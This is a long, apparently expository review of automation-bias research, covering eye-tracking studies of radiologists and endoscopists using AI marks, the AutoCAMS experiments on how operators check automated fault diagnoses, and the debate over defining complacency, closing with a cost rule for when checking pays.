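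Alberdi and colleagues could not assign readers to the two groups at random, and the groups may have differed in skill. The group with the software also did worse on the ten cancers that the software had marked correctly, at 81 per cent against 90, although this difference was not statistically significant. If those nine points reflect a difference between the groups, the software would account for about 16 of the 25 points on blank images.

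Alberdi and colleagues suggest two ways in which a missing mark could lead to a missed cancer. Readers may stop searching early and never see the abnormality, or they may see it, find it ambiguous, and dismiss it because it has no mark. The second would be hard to prevent by changing the protocol. The readers in this study had instructions to examine the films as usual before looking at the marks, and they still missed more cancers than the other group.

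They also had some reason to find an unmarked image reassuring. All 20 had used the program in an earlier trial, where it missed far fewer cancers, and it marked so much healthy tissue that an image without marks was informative. Four of the ten who later answered a questionnaire believed the program had missed the same proportion of cancers as before.

### Mammography with current AI

Gommers and colleagues asked 12 breast-screening radiologists from ten institutions to read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer, with and without the AI system Transpara. With the AI, the radiologists looked at less of the breast (9.5 per cent instead of 11.1) and spent longer looking at the lesions (5.4 seconds instead of 4.4). Total reading time hardly changed.

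With the AI, the readers' area under the curve, which measures how well they separate cancers from healthy cases (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance), rose from 0.93 to 0.97. Their sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, rose from 81.7 to 87.2 per cent, though this difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.06). Gommers and colleagues conclude that the AI made the search more efficient.

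With the AI's marks, the time spent on each region changed, but there was no sign that the radiologists looked at the lesions sooner. Their gaze first reached the lesion after 3.8 seconds with the AI and 3.4 seconds without it, a difference that may be due to chance.

These readers may even have relied on the AI too little. In an editorial that AuntMinnie quotes, the vision scientist Jeremy Wolfe noted that the AI alone had outperformed the radiologists working with it. But a rise in average accuracy across all 75 cancers cannot show how the readers did on the ones the AI missed.

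Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, studied those cancers directly. Ten readers from the breast-screening programme of Britain's National Health Service, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. They read the cases first without AI and then, six weeks later, with a program from the company Lunit. The researchers deliberately included many cases that the AI got wrong. It missed 14 of the 40 cancers and marked 14 of the 20 healthy cases.

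Median sensitivity for the 14 cancers that the AI missed fell from 71 per cent without AI (about ten cancers) to 39 per cent with it (five or six). On the same cases, readers made 0.47 fixations per second without AI and 0.44 with it.

Taib and colleagues, quoted in Hall's *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (2026), attribute the undetected cancers to reduced search effort. But the change in gaze, about one fewer fixation in a 30-second reading, seems small for so large an effect. One fixation could matter if it would have fallen on the cancer, but a fixation rate does not show where people looked. Some readers may have looked at the cancer and dismissed it because it had no mark.

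The readers coped better with false marks. On healthy cases that the AI had marked, specificity, the share correctly left alone, rose from 21 to 39 per cent with AI, and fixations were slightly shorter. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, six of the ten readers wrongly marked a suspicious area on one healthy mammogram when unaided, but only two did with AI, although the AI had placed three marks on it. The highest score on those marks was 35 out of 100, which readers may have found reassuringly low.

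This improvement makes the result on missed cancers harder to interpret. Readers may simply have become more reluctant to recall women for further tests in the second session, which would have led to both more missed cancers and fewer false alarms. Checking whether they also recalled fewer of the 26 cancers that the AI had marked correctly would help separate general caution from an effect of missing marks. Randomising the order of the sessions would also help. Forgetfulness is an unlikely explanation, because any memory of the cases should have improved the second reading.

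### Chest X-rays

Matsumoto and colleagues found a different gaze pattern. Three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays, 120 of which showed a single nodule or mass. In one session the researchers added boxes and described them as the output of an AI with 80 per cent sensitivity and specificity, but they had placed the boxes themselves to match those rates. In a second session, at least two weeks later, the radiologists read the same images without boxes.

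With boxes, the radiologists first looked at the lesion 1.3 seconds sooner on average and spent 1.3 seconds longer looking at it. They also took 4.9 seconds longer over each image, and their coverage of the lungs rose by 10.5 percentage points. Matsumoto and colleagues describe this as finding the lesion fast and then verifying it thoroughly. AuntMinnieEurope's *CTC CAD boosts readers' attention* (2015) reports a similar result from a 2015 eye-tracking study of colon CT scans, in which marks drew radiologists to polyps sooner but lengthened the reading.

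The session with boxes always came first, so the radiologists may have been slower partly because they were new to the task. More importantly, the gaze analysis covers only the 96 nodules that had a correct box, so it shows that the radiologists kept looking around after finding a marked nodule, but not how they searched images where the nodule had no box.

Two of the three radiologists found slightly more of the 24 unmarked nodules with boxes on display than without, 17 instead of 14 and 13 instead of 11. The third found only two, compared with 16 without boxes.

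That radiologist's overall results would have raised little concern. Finding 95 of the 96 marked nodules kept sensitivity across all 120 nodules at about 81 per cent with boxes, compared with 79 without. Specificity rose from 63 to 82 per cent. Both scores with boxes were close to the software's 80 per cent, and the radiologist's answers agreed with the boxes in 95 per cent of cases. The radiologist seems largely to have reproduced the software's output, including most of its misses.

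### Colonoscopy

In colonoscopy the camera partly determines the scanning order, because tissue comes into view only as the instrument moves. Troya, Fitting and colleagues (2022) controlled for this in *The influence of computer-aided polyp detection systems on reaction time* by showing the same 29 video clips to 21 people, 11 of them experienced. Each person watched the clips once with the software's boxes and once without, at least three weeks apart, and the order was reversed in half of the design.

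The boxes reduced the median distance that people's eyes travelled across the screen from 249 centimetres to 233. In the 12 clips that contained only false alarms, the distance fell from 369 centimetres to 330. People took about 2.9 seconds to react to a polyp with or without the boxes, although the software typically detected it after 1.16 seconds. They mistook healthy tissue for a polyp in six clips with the boxes and four without.

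Troya and colleagues suggest that people were waiting for a box to appear, which might be efficient but could lead them to miss a polyp the software did not detect. Their experiment could hardly settle the question, because people found a median of 16 of the 17 polyps in both conditions, which left little room for a difference to show.

Where endoscopists look seems to affect what they find. AGA's *Peripheral gaze guidance improves adenoma detection rate* reports a 400-patient randomised trial of eye-tracking feedback that guided endoscopists' gaze towards the edge of the screen. Endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a common type of precancerous polyp, in 53.3 per cent of patients with this guidance and 39.2 per cent without it. The trial did not test boxes, but if boxes narrow an endoscopist's search, they may also affect what the endoscopist finds.

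Recorded clips also leave out steering the instrument. *Eye-tracking dataset of endoscopist-AI teaming during colonoscopy* (2025) includes 80 segments of gaze data from live procedures alongside recordings of people watching videos. Radboud University Medical Center's *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Assisted Polyp Detection (Discovery System)* registers a completed study in which endoscopists wore eye-tracking glasses during colonoscopies on 52 patients. Neither source shows whether endoscopists miss more unmarked polyps when the AI is on.

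### Time saved or disease missed

A reader who looks less at unmarked areas may be using her time well. If the software finds nearly everything, most unmarked tissue is clear, and the time is better spent on doubtful regions. Alternatively, she may be leaving the search to the software and making omission errors whenever it misses an abnormality. In either case, her gaze would look much the same and her average accuracy could rise.

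As with uncued targets, the way to decide between these explanations is to compare how often readers find the same unmarked lesions with and without the software's marks on display. Readers have saved effort if they look less but still find as many, but the marks have done harm if readers find fewer. The comparison must use the same lesions because difficulty alone affects gaze. Jiang, Trieu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual search behaviour of readers interpreting mammograms with known different difficulty*, found that fixations were shortest on cases that were easy for both radiologists and AI, and longest on cases difficult for both.

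Three of the studies allow this comparison:

| Study | Unmarked lesions found without marks | Found with marks | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alberdi and colleagues | 46% where the image had no marks, 66% where marks were elsewhere | 21% and 53% | Different readers, not randomised |
| Taib and colleagues | 71% | 39% | Same readers, unaided session first |
| Matsumoto and colleagues | 41 of 72 readings | 32 of 72 readings | Same readers, session with marks first |

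Readers worked unaided first in Taib and colleagues' study and with marks first in Matsumoto and colleagues' study. Totals were lower with marks in both, so practice alone is unlikely to explain the results. But the difference on chest X-rays came entirely from one of three radiologists. The evidence that marks can make readers miss unmarked lesions is fairly strong for mammography, weak for chest X-rays and lacking for colonoscopy.

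A better experiment would randomise the order of the sessions and include enough unmarked lesions. It would also record how long each reader looked at those lesions, to distinguish the ones readers never looked at from the ones they saw and dismissed.

That distinction affects which remedy makes sense. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* (2026), the breast radiologist Filippo Pesapane advises trainees to form their own reading before opening the AI's output. This should protect the search, but a reader could still dismiss a faint abnormality she had seen when the software shows nothing there.

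Readers can miss more unmarked lesions and still do better overall. Suppose marks reduce detection of unmarked cancers by 32 percentage points, as in Taib and colleagues' study. If the software marks 90 per cent of cancers, readers detect more cancers overall as long as marks improve detection of the marked ones by more than about 3.6 points (0.1 × 32 ÷ 0.9). If it marks only 65 per cent, as it did in that deliberately difficult set of cases, they need a gain of more than 17 points. This assumes that the loss per unmarked cancer stays the same, but readers may be more careful when they know that the software often fails.

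Large trials suggest that the balance is often favourable. Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, describes a randomised trial of 105,915 women. The rate of invasive cancers appearing between screening rounds was 16 per cent lower with AI-supported screening than with reading by two radiologists without AI. The AI helped to sort the cases, so the result does not isolate the effect of marks.

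*Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* (2026) cites a pooled analysis of 28 randomised colonoscopy trials in which AI cut the rate of missed adenomas by 55 per cent. The analysis found no significant difference for sessile serrated lesions, which are flatter and harder to see, but a smaller analysis of seven trials found that endoscopists missed fewer of them with AI.

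## How often people check an automated diagnosis

An aid that names a fault, unlike one that marks where to look on a mammogram, gives the operator a diagnosis to test. Researchers can measure this checking by counting how many readings the operator consults before ordering the repair. Counting is difficult on an ordinary control panel, because the gauges are always visible and a glance at one leaves no record. Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology therefore used a simulation in which each reading stays hidden until the operator clicks on it.

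### A simulated spacecraft cabin

The simulation, AutoCAMS, represents a spacecraft's life-support system. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes a version with five subsystems, which control oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity. The subsystems run automatically until one of nine possible faults occurs. All nine are in the oxygen or nitrogen supply, and they include a blocked valve, a valve stuck open and a defective sensor.

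When a fault occurs, a red alarm comes on and a clock starts. The operator has to work out the cause and choose the matching repair from a menu. The repair takes 60 seconds, during which the affected subsystem has to be kept stable, manually or automatically. If she orders the wrong repair, the alarm stays red and the fault continues until she finds the right one. As side jobs, she also writes down the carbon dioxide level every minute and clicks on a symbol about twice a minute to confirm that the spacecraft is still in contact. Checking a diagnosis therefore leaves her less time for other work.

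Manzey and colleagues compared three versions of an automated aid, all of which displayed a diagnosis when the alarm came on. The diagnosis-only aid did nothing more. The advising aid also listed the actions for the operator to carry out. The acting aid carried out the actions itself once the operator had confirmed the diagnosis.

To test a diagnosis, the operator clicks on a tank, a flow meter or a graph of recent values. The reading appears for ten seconds, and the software logs the click. Each fault has its own pattern of symptoms, so two to four readings are enough to check most diagnoses. The most complex faults are harder to check because two causes fit the same readings. The operator can tell them apart only by changing something in the system and watching the effect.

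### Three measures of checking

The simplest measure is the time from the alarm to the operator's first repair order, whether or not the order is right. This is easy to record but ambiguous, because an operator who takes 30 seconds may be checking thoroughly or may be busy with the carbon dioxide log.

The other two measures are cross-verification rates. For every fault, the researchers identified the readings that could help test the diagnosis (the relevant readings) and which of those an operator needs to be sure of it (the necessary readings). They calculated the share of each set that the operator opened. A reading counts only if the operator opened it between the alarm and the first repair order, because later readings cannot have influenced the decision. Any interventions the fault calls for also count as necessary steps.

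Suppose the aid reports a leaking nitrogen valve. Eight readings are relevant to checking this diagnosis, and four of them are necessary. The operator opens three of the necessary readings and one of the others, then orders the repair 25 seconds after the alarm. She has opened 75 per cent of the necessary readings and 50 per cent of all the relevant ones.

An operator can score 75 per cent and still have skipped the reading that distinguishes a leak from a similar fault. She then has no more reason to accept the diagnosis than the alternative. Similarly, an operator who opens both readings for a complex fault but skips both interventions has completed half the steps and still cannot tell which of the two causes is correct.

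These measures also depend on the researchers' list of necessary checks. In AutoCAMS the list is unusually easy to defend, because the researchers know every possible fault and its symptoms. The list doesn't determine whether a person should make every check on it.

### What people check while the aid is right

Manzey and colleagues ran two experiments, the first with 56 engineering students in four groups of 14. Three groups used one aid each, and the fourth worked without any. All the students first learned to diagnose faults by hand in a four-and-a-half-hour session, and passed a test on it. On the second day, the experimenters told the aided groups that their aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check its diagnoses before ordering a repair.

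The experiment then ran for five blocks of 40 minutes, each with six faults. Everyone worked by hand in the first and last blocks, and the aided groups had their aids in the middle three. With the aids, participants chose the right repair almost every time, compared with about 91 per cent of the time for the group working by hand.

Across these three blocks, the aided participants opened an average of 93.5 per cent of the necessary readings. This share did not fall, but the share of relevant readings they opened did. Manzey and colleagues interpret this as people learning to work efficiently, dropping readings that were merely useful and keeping those they needed. A researcher who had recorded only the relevant readings would have seen checking decline over two hours with a reliable aid, and could easily have called it complacency.

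Participants also checked less thoroughly when checking took more work. They completed 97.6 per cent of the necessary steps when two readings were enough, 93.1 per cent when they needed three or four, and 91.1 per cent when they also had to intervene. The drop for the hardest faults was largest among participants with the acting aid. Most of them opened the necessary readings but tended to leave out the interventions.

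Participants with the acting aid also accepted diagnoses faster, taking about 21 seconds on average, compared with 28 for the other two aided groups. All three aids gave the same diagnoses, so better information cannot explain the difference. Manzey and colleagues suggest that these participants never had to adjust the system themselves after ordering a repair and carried that habit over to the checking stage. Confirming a diagnosis also brought them a larger and more immediate reward, since the aid then did the remaining work.

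In 2002, Lorenz and others found the reverse with much the same task. People with the most automated aid spent more time cross-checking its diagnoses than people with a less automated one. But that aid acted by itself unless the operator vetoed it within a fixed period. Checking during that period didn't delay the repair, whereas any checking in the 2012 experiment did. The two results are compatible if people check less when checking holds them up, but practice effects in the older study make its result hard to interpret.

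### The first wrong diagnosis

After 18 correct diagnoses across three blocks, the aid gave a wrong one. Of the 14 people in each aided group, six followed the wrong diagnosis with the diagnosis-only aid, seven with the advising aid and five with the acting aid. In the group without an aid, 13 of 14 diagnosed the same fault correctly. Trained people could evidently diagnose this fault, so most of the errors in the aided groups came from seeing the wrong diagnosis.

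The differences between the three aids were not statistically significant. With 14 people in each group, one person accounts for seven percentage points, so the experiment could have detected only a very large difference. Other research suggests that the amount of automation matters. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2001 study by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots dealt with ice on the wings or tail of a simulated aircraft. Wrong information from an aid made the pilots' decisions worse, and the effect was greater when the aid also recommended what to do.

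In the first experiment, 18 people followed the aid's wrong diagnosis. Eleven of them had opened every reading needed to check it, and those readings plainly contradicted the diagnosis. Incomplete checking could explain the error for only the other seven. On average, the people who made the error had opened about as large a share of the necessary readings as the people who avoided it.

Participants who caught the error spent longer on each reading when the readings conflicted with the diagnosis, while those who missed it spent no longer than they had when the aid was right. The two groups had not differed in this way in the earlier blocks.

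Manzey and colleagues took this as a sign that some people had opened the readings without properly attending to them. They compared this to inattentional blindness, in which a person looks straight at something and fails to notice it. Because the participants were well trained and the evidence was clear, the researchers thought it unlikely that these people had seen the contradiction and decided to trust the aid anyway, or had failed to understand it.

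People who notice a contradiction naturally stop to think about it, so the extra seconds may be a result of noticing rather than its cause. Someone who saw the conflicting value and immediately dismissed it as a faulty gauge would also have left much the same timing record as someone who missed it. To tell these cases apart, the researchers had to ask people what they had seen.

### Looking without taking in

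The second experiment was designed to do this. Its 88 participants, again engineering students, all used the acting aid. According to *Misuse of automation*, an earlier conference report on the same experiment by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, only people who had passed a 45-minute test of manual diagnosis could take part, and the experimenters warned them always to cross-check the aid.

At the end of the session, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. As soon as a participant accepted or rejected it, the simulation stopped and the experimenters asked what the aid had diagnosed, which readings the participant had opened to check it, and how the critical readings related to one another. By comparing the answers with the log, they could distinguish participants who had not looked at the readings, those who had looked but could not report what they showed, and those who had understood the evidence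 but overruled it.

Eleven people followed the wrong diagnosis. Six of them had not opened all the necessary readings. Five had, but four of those five could not correctly recall what they had seen. Three said that the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level, when it had been much lower. The fourth could not recall a critical relation between two readings, although he had opened both, according to the log. Only one of the 11 knew that the readings contradicted the diagnosis, and he could not give a clear reason for having followed it.

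The three mistaken reports about nitrogen flow described it as standard, which is what one would expect if the aid's diagnosis had been right. The participants seem to have reported the value that the diagnosis implied. They may have misread the display because they expected that value, or they may have read it without much thought and assumed the value when the experimenters asked. In either case, their reading of the display did not independently test the diagnosis.

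Ordinary forgetting is a less likely explanation. People answered the questions immediately after making their decision, and of the 77 who rejected the wrong diagnosis, only four failed to recall all the necessary readings they had opened. However, the comparison is not entirely fair, because someone who has just found a contradiction has a good reason to remember it. The finding also rests on only four people, although it agrees with the timing data from the first experiment.

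Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias (not looking) from strong automation bias (looking but deferring to the aid). A person who opens a reading but takes nothing in complicates this distinction. In the log, she appears to have strong bias because she opened the reading. But she never weighed the evidence against the aid's advice, so her problem is closer to that of someone who did not look.

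The effect also occurs with readings that people can see without clicking. Manzey and colleagues cite a 2007 flight-simulator study by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens that recorded where pilots looked. Some pilots looked at the flight management system's mode indicator and still made an error about the mode.

### How one early failure changes checking

Manzey and colleagues also used the second experiment to study how checking changes with experience. They expected each correct diagnosis to raise trust and make checking seem less worthwhile, and they expected people to skip more checks if skipping had no bad consequences. A wrong diagnosis should reverse this and have a much stronger effect than a correct one.

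The experimenters divided the participants into four groups of 22. Two groups worked for 30 minutes and received five correct diagnoses before the wrong one at the end. The other two worked for two hours and received 20. Within each pair, one group also received a wrong diagnosis at the start. They told everyone to expect five blocks of 30 minutes, so that nobody would know when the session was about to end.

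Over two hours, participants who had experienced an early failure opened an average of 97.4 per cent of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0 per cent for those who had not. The second group therefore skipped about three times as large a share. If each of 20 diagnoses required three readings, the average participant would have skipped one or two of the 60 in the first group and about five in the second.

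Participants rated their trust in the aid on a ten-point scale, in a question hidden among others about the rest of the system. Ratings dropped sharply after the early failure and were still low after five correct diagnoses. It took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for the one wrong one, and even then trust stayed below that of the group whose aid had not yet failed. Checking did not return to its earlier level as trust recovered, and participants who had seen the aid fail kept opening nearly all the necessary readings throughout the session. A researcher who measured only trust would have wrongly concluded that these participants were becoming less cautious.

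The checking data showed little sign of the other expected process. Among people who had seen only correct diagnoses, trust rose for three blocks, but the share of necessary readings they opened did not change significantly. Two hours may be too short for such a change. Manzey and colleagues point out that in real workplaces these effects develop over months and years.

An early failure also made people less likely to follow the wrong diagnosis at the end. Nine of the 44 people without one did so (about 20 per cent), against two of the 44 with one (4.5 per cent). The benefit came almost entirely from the shorter sessions:

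| Correct diagnoses just before the final wrong one | Followed it, no earlier failure | Followed it, one earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

After two hours the groups differed by a single person. The extra checking had lasted, but the numbers are too small to tell whether the protection had too. There is also no sign that a longer run of correct diagnoses made people more gullible. Among those who had never seen the aid fail, fewer followed it after 20 correct diagnoses than after five, though this could easily be chance.

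### Missed alarms and wrong diagnoses in training

If seeing an aid fail makes people more careful, employers could expose trainees to failures. Two earlier Berlin experiments tested this, and together they show that the effect depends on the kind of failure.

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey recruited 24 engineering students and excluded one for not following instructions. They told all the students that the diagnostic aid could fail. During training, the aid missed two of ten faults for half of the students, and the experimenter gave feedback to make sure they noticed. It worked perfectly for the other half.

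All of them then worked for 100 minutes and dealt with 14 faults. The aid gave no alarm for the tenth and thirteenth, and it misdiagnosed the fourteenth. This let the researchers study two kinds of checking: opening readings while the aid was silent, to check that nothing was wrong, and opening them after an alarm, to check the diagnosis. Research on warning systems makes a similar distinction between how people respond to an alarm and how far they relax when there is none.

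Trainees who had experienced missed alarms checked more while the aid was silent. In the two minutes before a fault they opened about 19 readings a minute, against 14 for the others. When the aid first missed a fault in the test, 18 per cent of them did not notice the fault before the cabin reached an extreme state, compared with 80 per cent of the group that had only heard about failures. By the second missed alarm the gap had almost closed, at 18 and 22 per cent. Experiencing one missed alarm during the test seems to have made the second group more watchful than a general warning had.

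None of this made people more careful about diagnoses. Both groups opened about 60 per cent of the relevant readings before accepting one. At the end, 74 per cent of all participants followed the wrong diagnosis, with almost no difference between the groups. By then everyone had worked through at least two faults in the test itself that the aid had failed to flag.

The companion experiment reversed the design and gave trainees wrong diagnoses. Bahner and colleagues report that these trainees later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than a control group did, but opened no more readings while the aid was silent. The second result came from an exploratory analysis, so it is weaker evidence. Even so, both results fit with the other experiment, in which missed alarms taught people to watch the system when the aid was silent.

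Bahner and colleagues regard this as good judgement by the participants, who distinguished the parts of the aid that had failed from those that had not. A missed alarm need not mean that the diagnoses are unreliable. For training, though, it means that people have to see each function fail before they will be careful about all of them. The result also contrasts with that of Muir and Moray, who found in 1996 that distrust of one part of an automated system spread to others.

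*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The Berlin results support the point about instructions, since every participant had heard that the aid could fail and many followed it anyway. Training with real failures helped more, but it did not eliminate errors, so its benefits are consistent with the review.

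### Checking after a night without sleep

The Berlin laboratory tested whether tired people rely more on an aid. In the study, 32 engineering students worked with AutoCAMS once during the day and once between four and eight in the morning, after more than 20 hours awake. Half had the diagnosis-only aid and half had the acting aid.

Participants checked the automated diagnoses more at night. They opened 97 per cent of the necessary readings, compared with 92 per cent by day, and took about 23 seconds to accept or reject a diagnosis, compared with about 20 by day. The aid gave its first wrong diagnosis at the end of the second session, which took place by day for half of the participants and at night for the others. Seven of the 16 who received the wrong diagnosis by day followed it, compared with one of the 16 who received it at night.

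The researchers suggest that people who knew they were impaired took extra care to avoid mistakes, or kept themselves busy to stay awake. The extra checking had a downside, as participants responded more slowly to the connection symbol at night and said that the work took more effort. With a heavier workload they might have had no attention left for the extra checking, so the result is poor evidence that tired operators check more in general. It does show that fatigue does not automatically lower the checking rate, and that people can check more when they think they need to.

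### How much a checking rate can reveal

The experiments gave different results on whether people who follow a wrong diagnosis check less than people who catch it. In Bahner and colleagues' study, those who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened 49 per cent of the relevant readings for the nine earlier faults, while those who rejected it had opened 89 per cent. When the aid failed by day in the sleep study, the seven people who followed it opened about 62 per cent of the necessary readings on average, and the nine who did not opened all of them. In Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, the share of necessary readings opened hardly differed between the two groups.

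| Experiment | People who followed the wrong diagnosis | Of these, how many had made a full check |
|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | 74% of 23 | About 20% |
| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | 18 of 42 | 11 of 18 |
| Manzey and colleagues, second experiment | 11 of 88 | 5 of 11 |

Part of the explanation may be how much people checked. In Bahner and colleagues' study, checking was patchy and varied widely between people, so skipped readings could account for most of the errors. In the 2012 experiments, nearly everyone opened almost all the readings, so differences in checking could explain little, and the remaining errors had to come largely from what people did with the readings. The measures also differ slightly. The 60 per cent in Bahner and colleagues' study refers to relevant readings and the 93.5 per cent in the 2012 experiments to necessary ones, so the two figures are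 not directly comparable.

A low checking rate is therefore a warning sign, because a person who has not opened a reading cannot see that it contradicts the diagnosis. But it is a poor guide to whether a particular person will make an error. Manzey and colleagues note that, of the participants in their second experiment who had never seen the aid fail, almost all neglected some checks but only a minority followed the wrong diagnosis.

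A high checking rate is weaker evidence of safety than it appears, because to catch a wrong diagnosis an operator has to open the reading that contradicts it and also take in what it says. Suppose one of four necessary readings reveals the error. An operator who opens three of the four at random has a checking rate of 75 per cent, and if she takes in nine out of ten readings she opens, she catches the error about 68 per cent of the time. A colleague who opens all four has a checking rate of 100 per cent, but if he takes in only half of what he opens, he catches the error 50 per cent of the time.

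The high rates of checking in these experiments may also be partly due to the setting. The participants were students who had just learned which readings to open and had heard an explicit warning to do so. Some may have kept opening them because that was the procedure, long after they had stopped expecting to find anything. Operators whose supervisor reviews the logs would have a similar reason to open the readings.

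The time an operator spends on each reading shows some of what a count of checks misses. If she spends no longer on a reading that contradicts the aid than on one that agrees with it, she has probably not noticed the conflict. Her times have to be compared with her own usual pace, because some people read faster than others. This measure also works only when the aid is wrong. While the aid was right, people who would later miss its error spent as long on each reading as people who would catch it, so timing did not predict who would miss it. Asking people what a reading showed has the same limitation, because someone who took in nothing can infer the answer from a correct diagnosis.

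## How to tell too little checking from efficient checking

An operator who skips a check may be neglecting her job or using the time for something more important. Researchers in the AutoCAMS experiments could partly avoid this question because they knew which readings would confirm or refute each diagnosis. In most monitoring, the necessary checks aren't known in advance. A pilot's engine gauges, for example, are nearly always normal, and it isn't obvious whether she should look at them every five seconds or every fifty. Much of the debate about how to decide concerns a single experiment.

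### The 1993 monitoring experiment

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) describes a flight simulation in which participants had three tasks at once. They did two by hand, keeping the aircraft on target with a joystick and managing its fuel. An automated system handled the third, monitoring for system malfunctions. When it failed to deal with one, participants had to notice and step in.

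The study had 40 participants and ran for four 30-minute sessions. The experimenters varied the automation's reliability, meaning the share of malfunctions it caught. Reliability stayed high or low throughout for some participants and switched between the two every ten minutes for others.

Participants whose automation had variable reliability detected about 82 per cent of its failures, while those whose automation had constant reliability detected only about 33 per cent. The difference emerged after about 20 minutes. When watching for malfunctions was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whatever the reliability, so the failures were easy enough to see and people missed them because they had other work. Parasuraman and colleagues concluded that constant reliability had induced complacency.

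Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *Considering Subjective Trust and Monitoring Behavior in Assessing Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, repeated the 1993 experiment and compared their results with the original ones. They note that the 1993 participants did about as badly with constantly low reliability as with constantly high reliability. This fits poorly with the idea that people relaxed because the automation was good. In the 2004 version, the automation left seven of every 16 malfunctions uncorrected at the low level, compared with two at the high level. People who saw it fail that often had little reason to think it needed no watching.

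Learning may be part of the explanation. Farrell and Lewandowsky (2000), in *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, built a computer model, a network of simple linked units that learns from experience. It reproduced the basic decline in monitoring, the difference between constant and variable reliability, and the benefit of occasionally handing the task back to the operator. The network has no opinion of the automation, so the effect can arise without overtrust or carelessness, although the model cannot show that it did so in 1993.

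### Moray and Inagaki's objection

In 2000, Moray and Inagaki argued that a missed failure does not prove complacency. An operator who divides her attention optimally between several tasks will still miss some signals, because she cannot look everywhere at once. Anyone who calls her complacent therefore has to specify how often she should have looked.

In Bagheri and Jamieson's version of the task, participants had ten seconds to notice a failure before the gauge reset itself. If failures begin at random moments, a participant who looks at the gauges once every 15 seconds will catch two thirds of them. That is the right interval if looking more often would harm her performance on the other tasks more than it helped her catch failures, so she can miss a third of the failures without doing anything wrong. On the same simple model, a participant who detects 82 per cent of failures is looking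 about every 12 seconds, and one who detects 33 per cent is looking about every 30. The 1993 results show that the groups differed, but not which was closer to the right interval.

Moray and Inagaki, quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on safety investigations, write that to call behaviour complacent "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals". An investigator who infers that a pilot was complacent because he missed a warning cannot then use complacency to explain why he missed it. Merritt and colleagues describe this reasoning as somewhat circular.

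With a standard, researchers could also recognise the opposite fault, which is checking too much. In a 2003 article, Moray used "scepticism" for looking at an automated system more often than necessary, and "eutectic" for looking at the right rate. A sceptical operator may catch every failure of the automation and still do her job badly because she neglects other things, such as the fuel.

### Attempts to set a standard

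The simplest way to judge whether people checked too little is to compare them with another group. Participants with variable reliability had the same three tasks and caught far more failures, so catching them was possible. Doing so may not have harmed their other work, since Bagheri and Jamieson found no significant difference between their groups in steering or fuel management. However, each of the four groups had only six people, too few to detect a modest loss.

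The groups also had different reasons to look, because the automation failed an average of 4.5 times in ten minutes when its reliability varied, compared with twice when reliability was constantly high. An ideal monitor would probably look more often in the first case. Comparing automated with manual monitoring raises the same difficulty. Merritt and colleagues cite a 1993 experiment by May and others in which people detected fewer problems with automation than by hand, even when the automation was unreliable. But people doing the task by hand have to catch every malfunction themselves, so they have more reason to watch.

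Bagheri and Jamieson measured how often people looked at the gauges. They used an eye tracker to record the gaze of 24 participants 30 times a second during two hours of work, then calculated the average time between looks. Participants whose automation was constantly highly reliable left significantly longer gaps than the other three groups and detected the fewest failures. Those whose automation had constantly low reliability did about as well as those with variable reliability, unlike in the original 1993 study. Bagheri and Jamieson suspect that this is due to some difference in procedure that the 1993 article didn't describe.

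They nevertheless doubted that the group whose automation had constantly high reliability was complacent. The gaps between this group's looks lengthened over the first half hour but then shortened towards those of the other groups. Complacency should have kept growing with experience of reliable automation. These participants also trusted the automation no more than the others, and they had the least confidence in their own monitoring. They may have suspected they were missing failures, since nobody told them when they missed one.

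This defence is weaker than it looks. The groups did not differ significantly in how they changed over time, so the convergence might be due to chance. The comparison of trust ratings had only about a 30 per cent chance of detecting a difference. Even if the participants corrected themselves after half an hour, they may have looked too rarely before then.

Bahner and colleagues based their standard for adequate checking on a task analysis that listed the AutoCAMS readings that could test each diagnosis. This avoids circularity, because an observer can find that someone checked too little even when the aid was right and nothing went wrong. But the list cannot be used to judge whether being sure of a diagnosis is worth the time spent checking.

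A standard for telling too little checking from efficient checking has to include costs. In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson assigned a cost to each way of dividing attention in the flight simulation and calculated which had the lowest. Participants whose automation was constantly highly reliable monitored at a higher cost than the others, so by this standard they did monitor badly. But they became more efficient over time, which is not what one would expect if long experience with good automation had made them complacent.

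### A rule for when a check pays

The same idea gives a simple rule for a single check. Let p be the chance that the aid is wrong, s the chance that a check reveals the error, L the loss from an unnoticed error, and c the cost of checking. An operator who accepts the output without checking expects to lose pL. If she checks, she pays c and still suffers the loss when the aid is wrong and the check fails to reveal it:

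expected cost of checking = c + p(1 − s)L

Checking is cheaper when this is less than pL, which simplifies to:

p × s × L > c

A check saves time overall when the average loss it prevents is greater than the time it takes. Suppose an unnoticed error wastes 500 seconds, and a check takes ten seconds and reveals nine errors in ten. If the aid is wrong 2 per cent of the time, a check prevents an average loss of 0.02 × 0.9 × 500 = 9 seconds, which is less than the ten seconds it takes, so checking is not worthwhile. If the aid is wrong 5 per cent of the time, a check prevents an average loss of 22.5 seconds and is worthwhile. The break-even error rate is about 2.2 per cent, or one output in 45.

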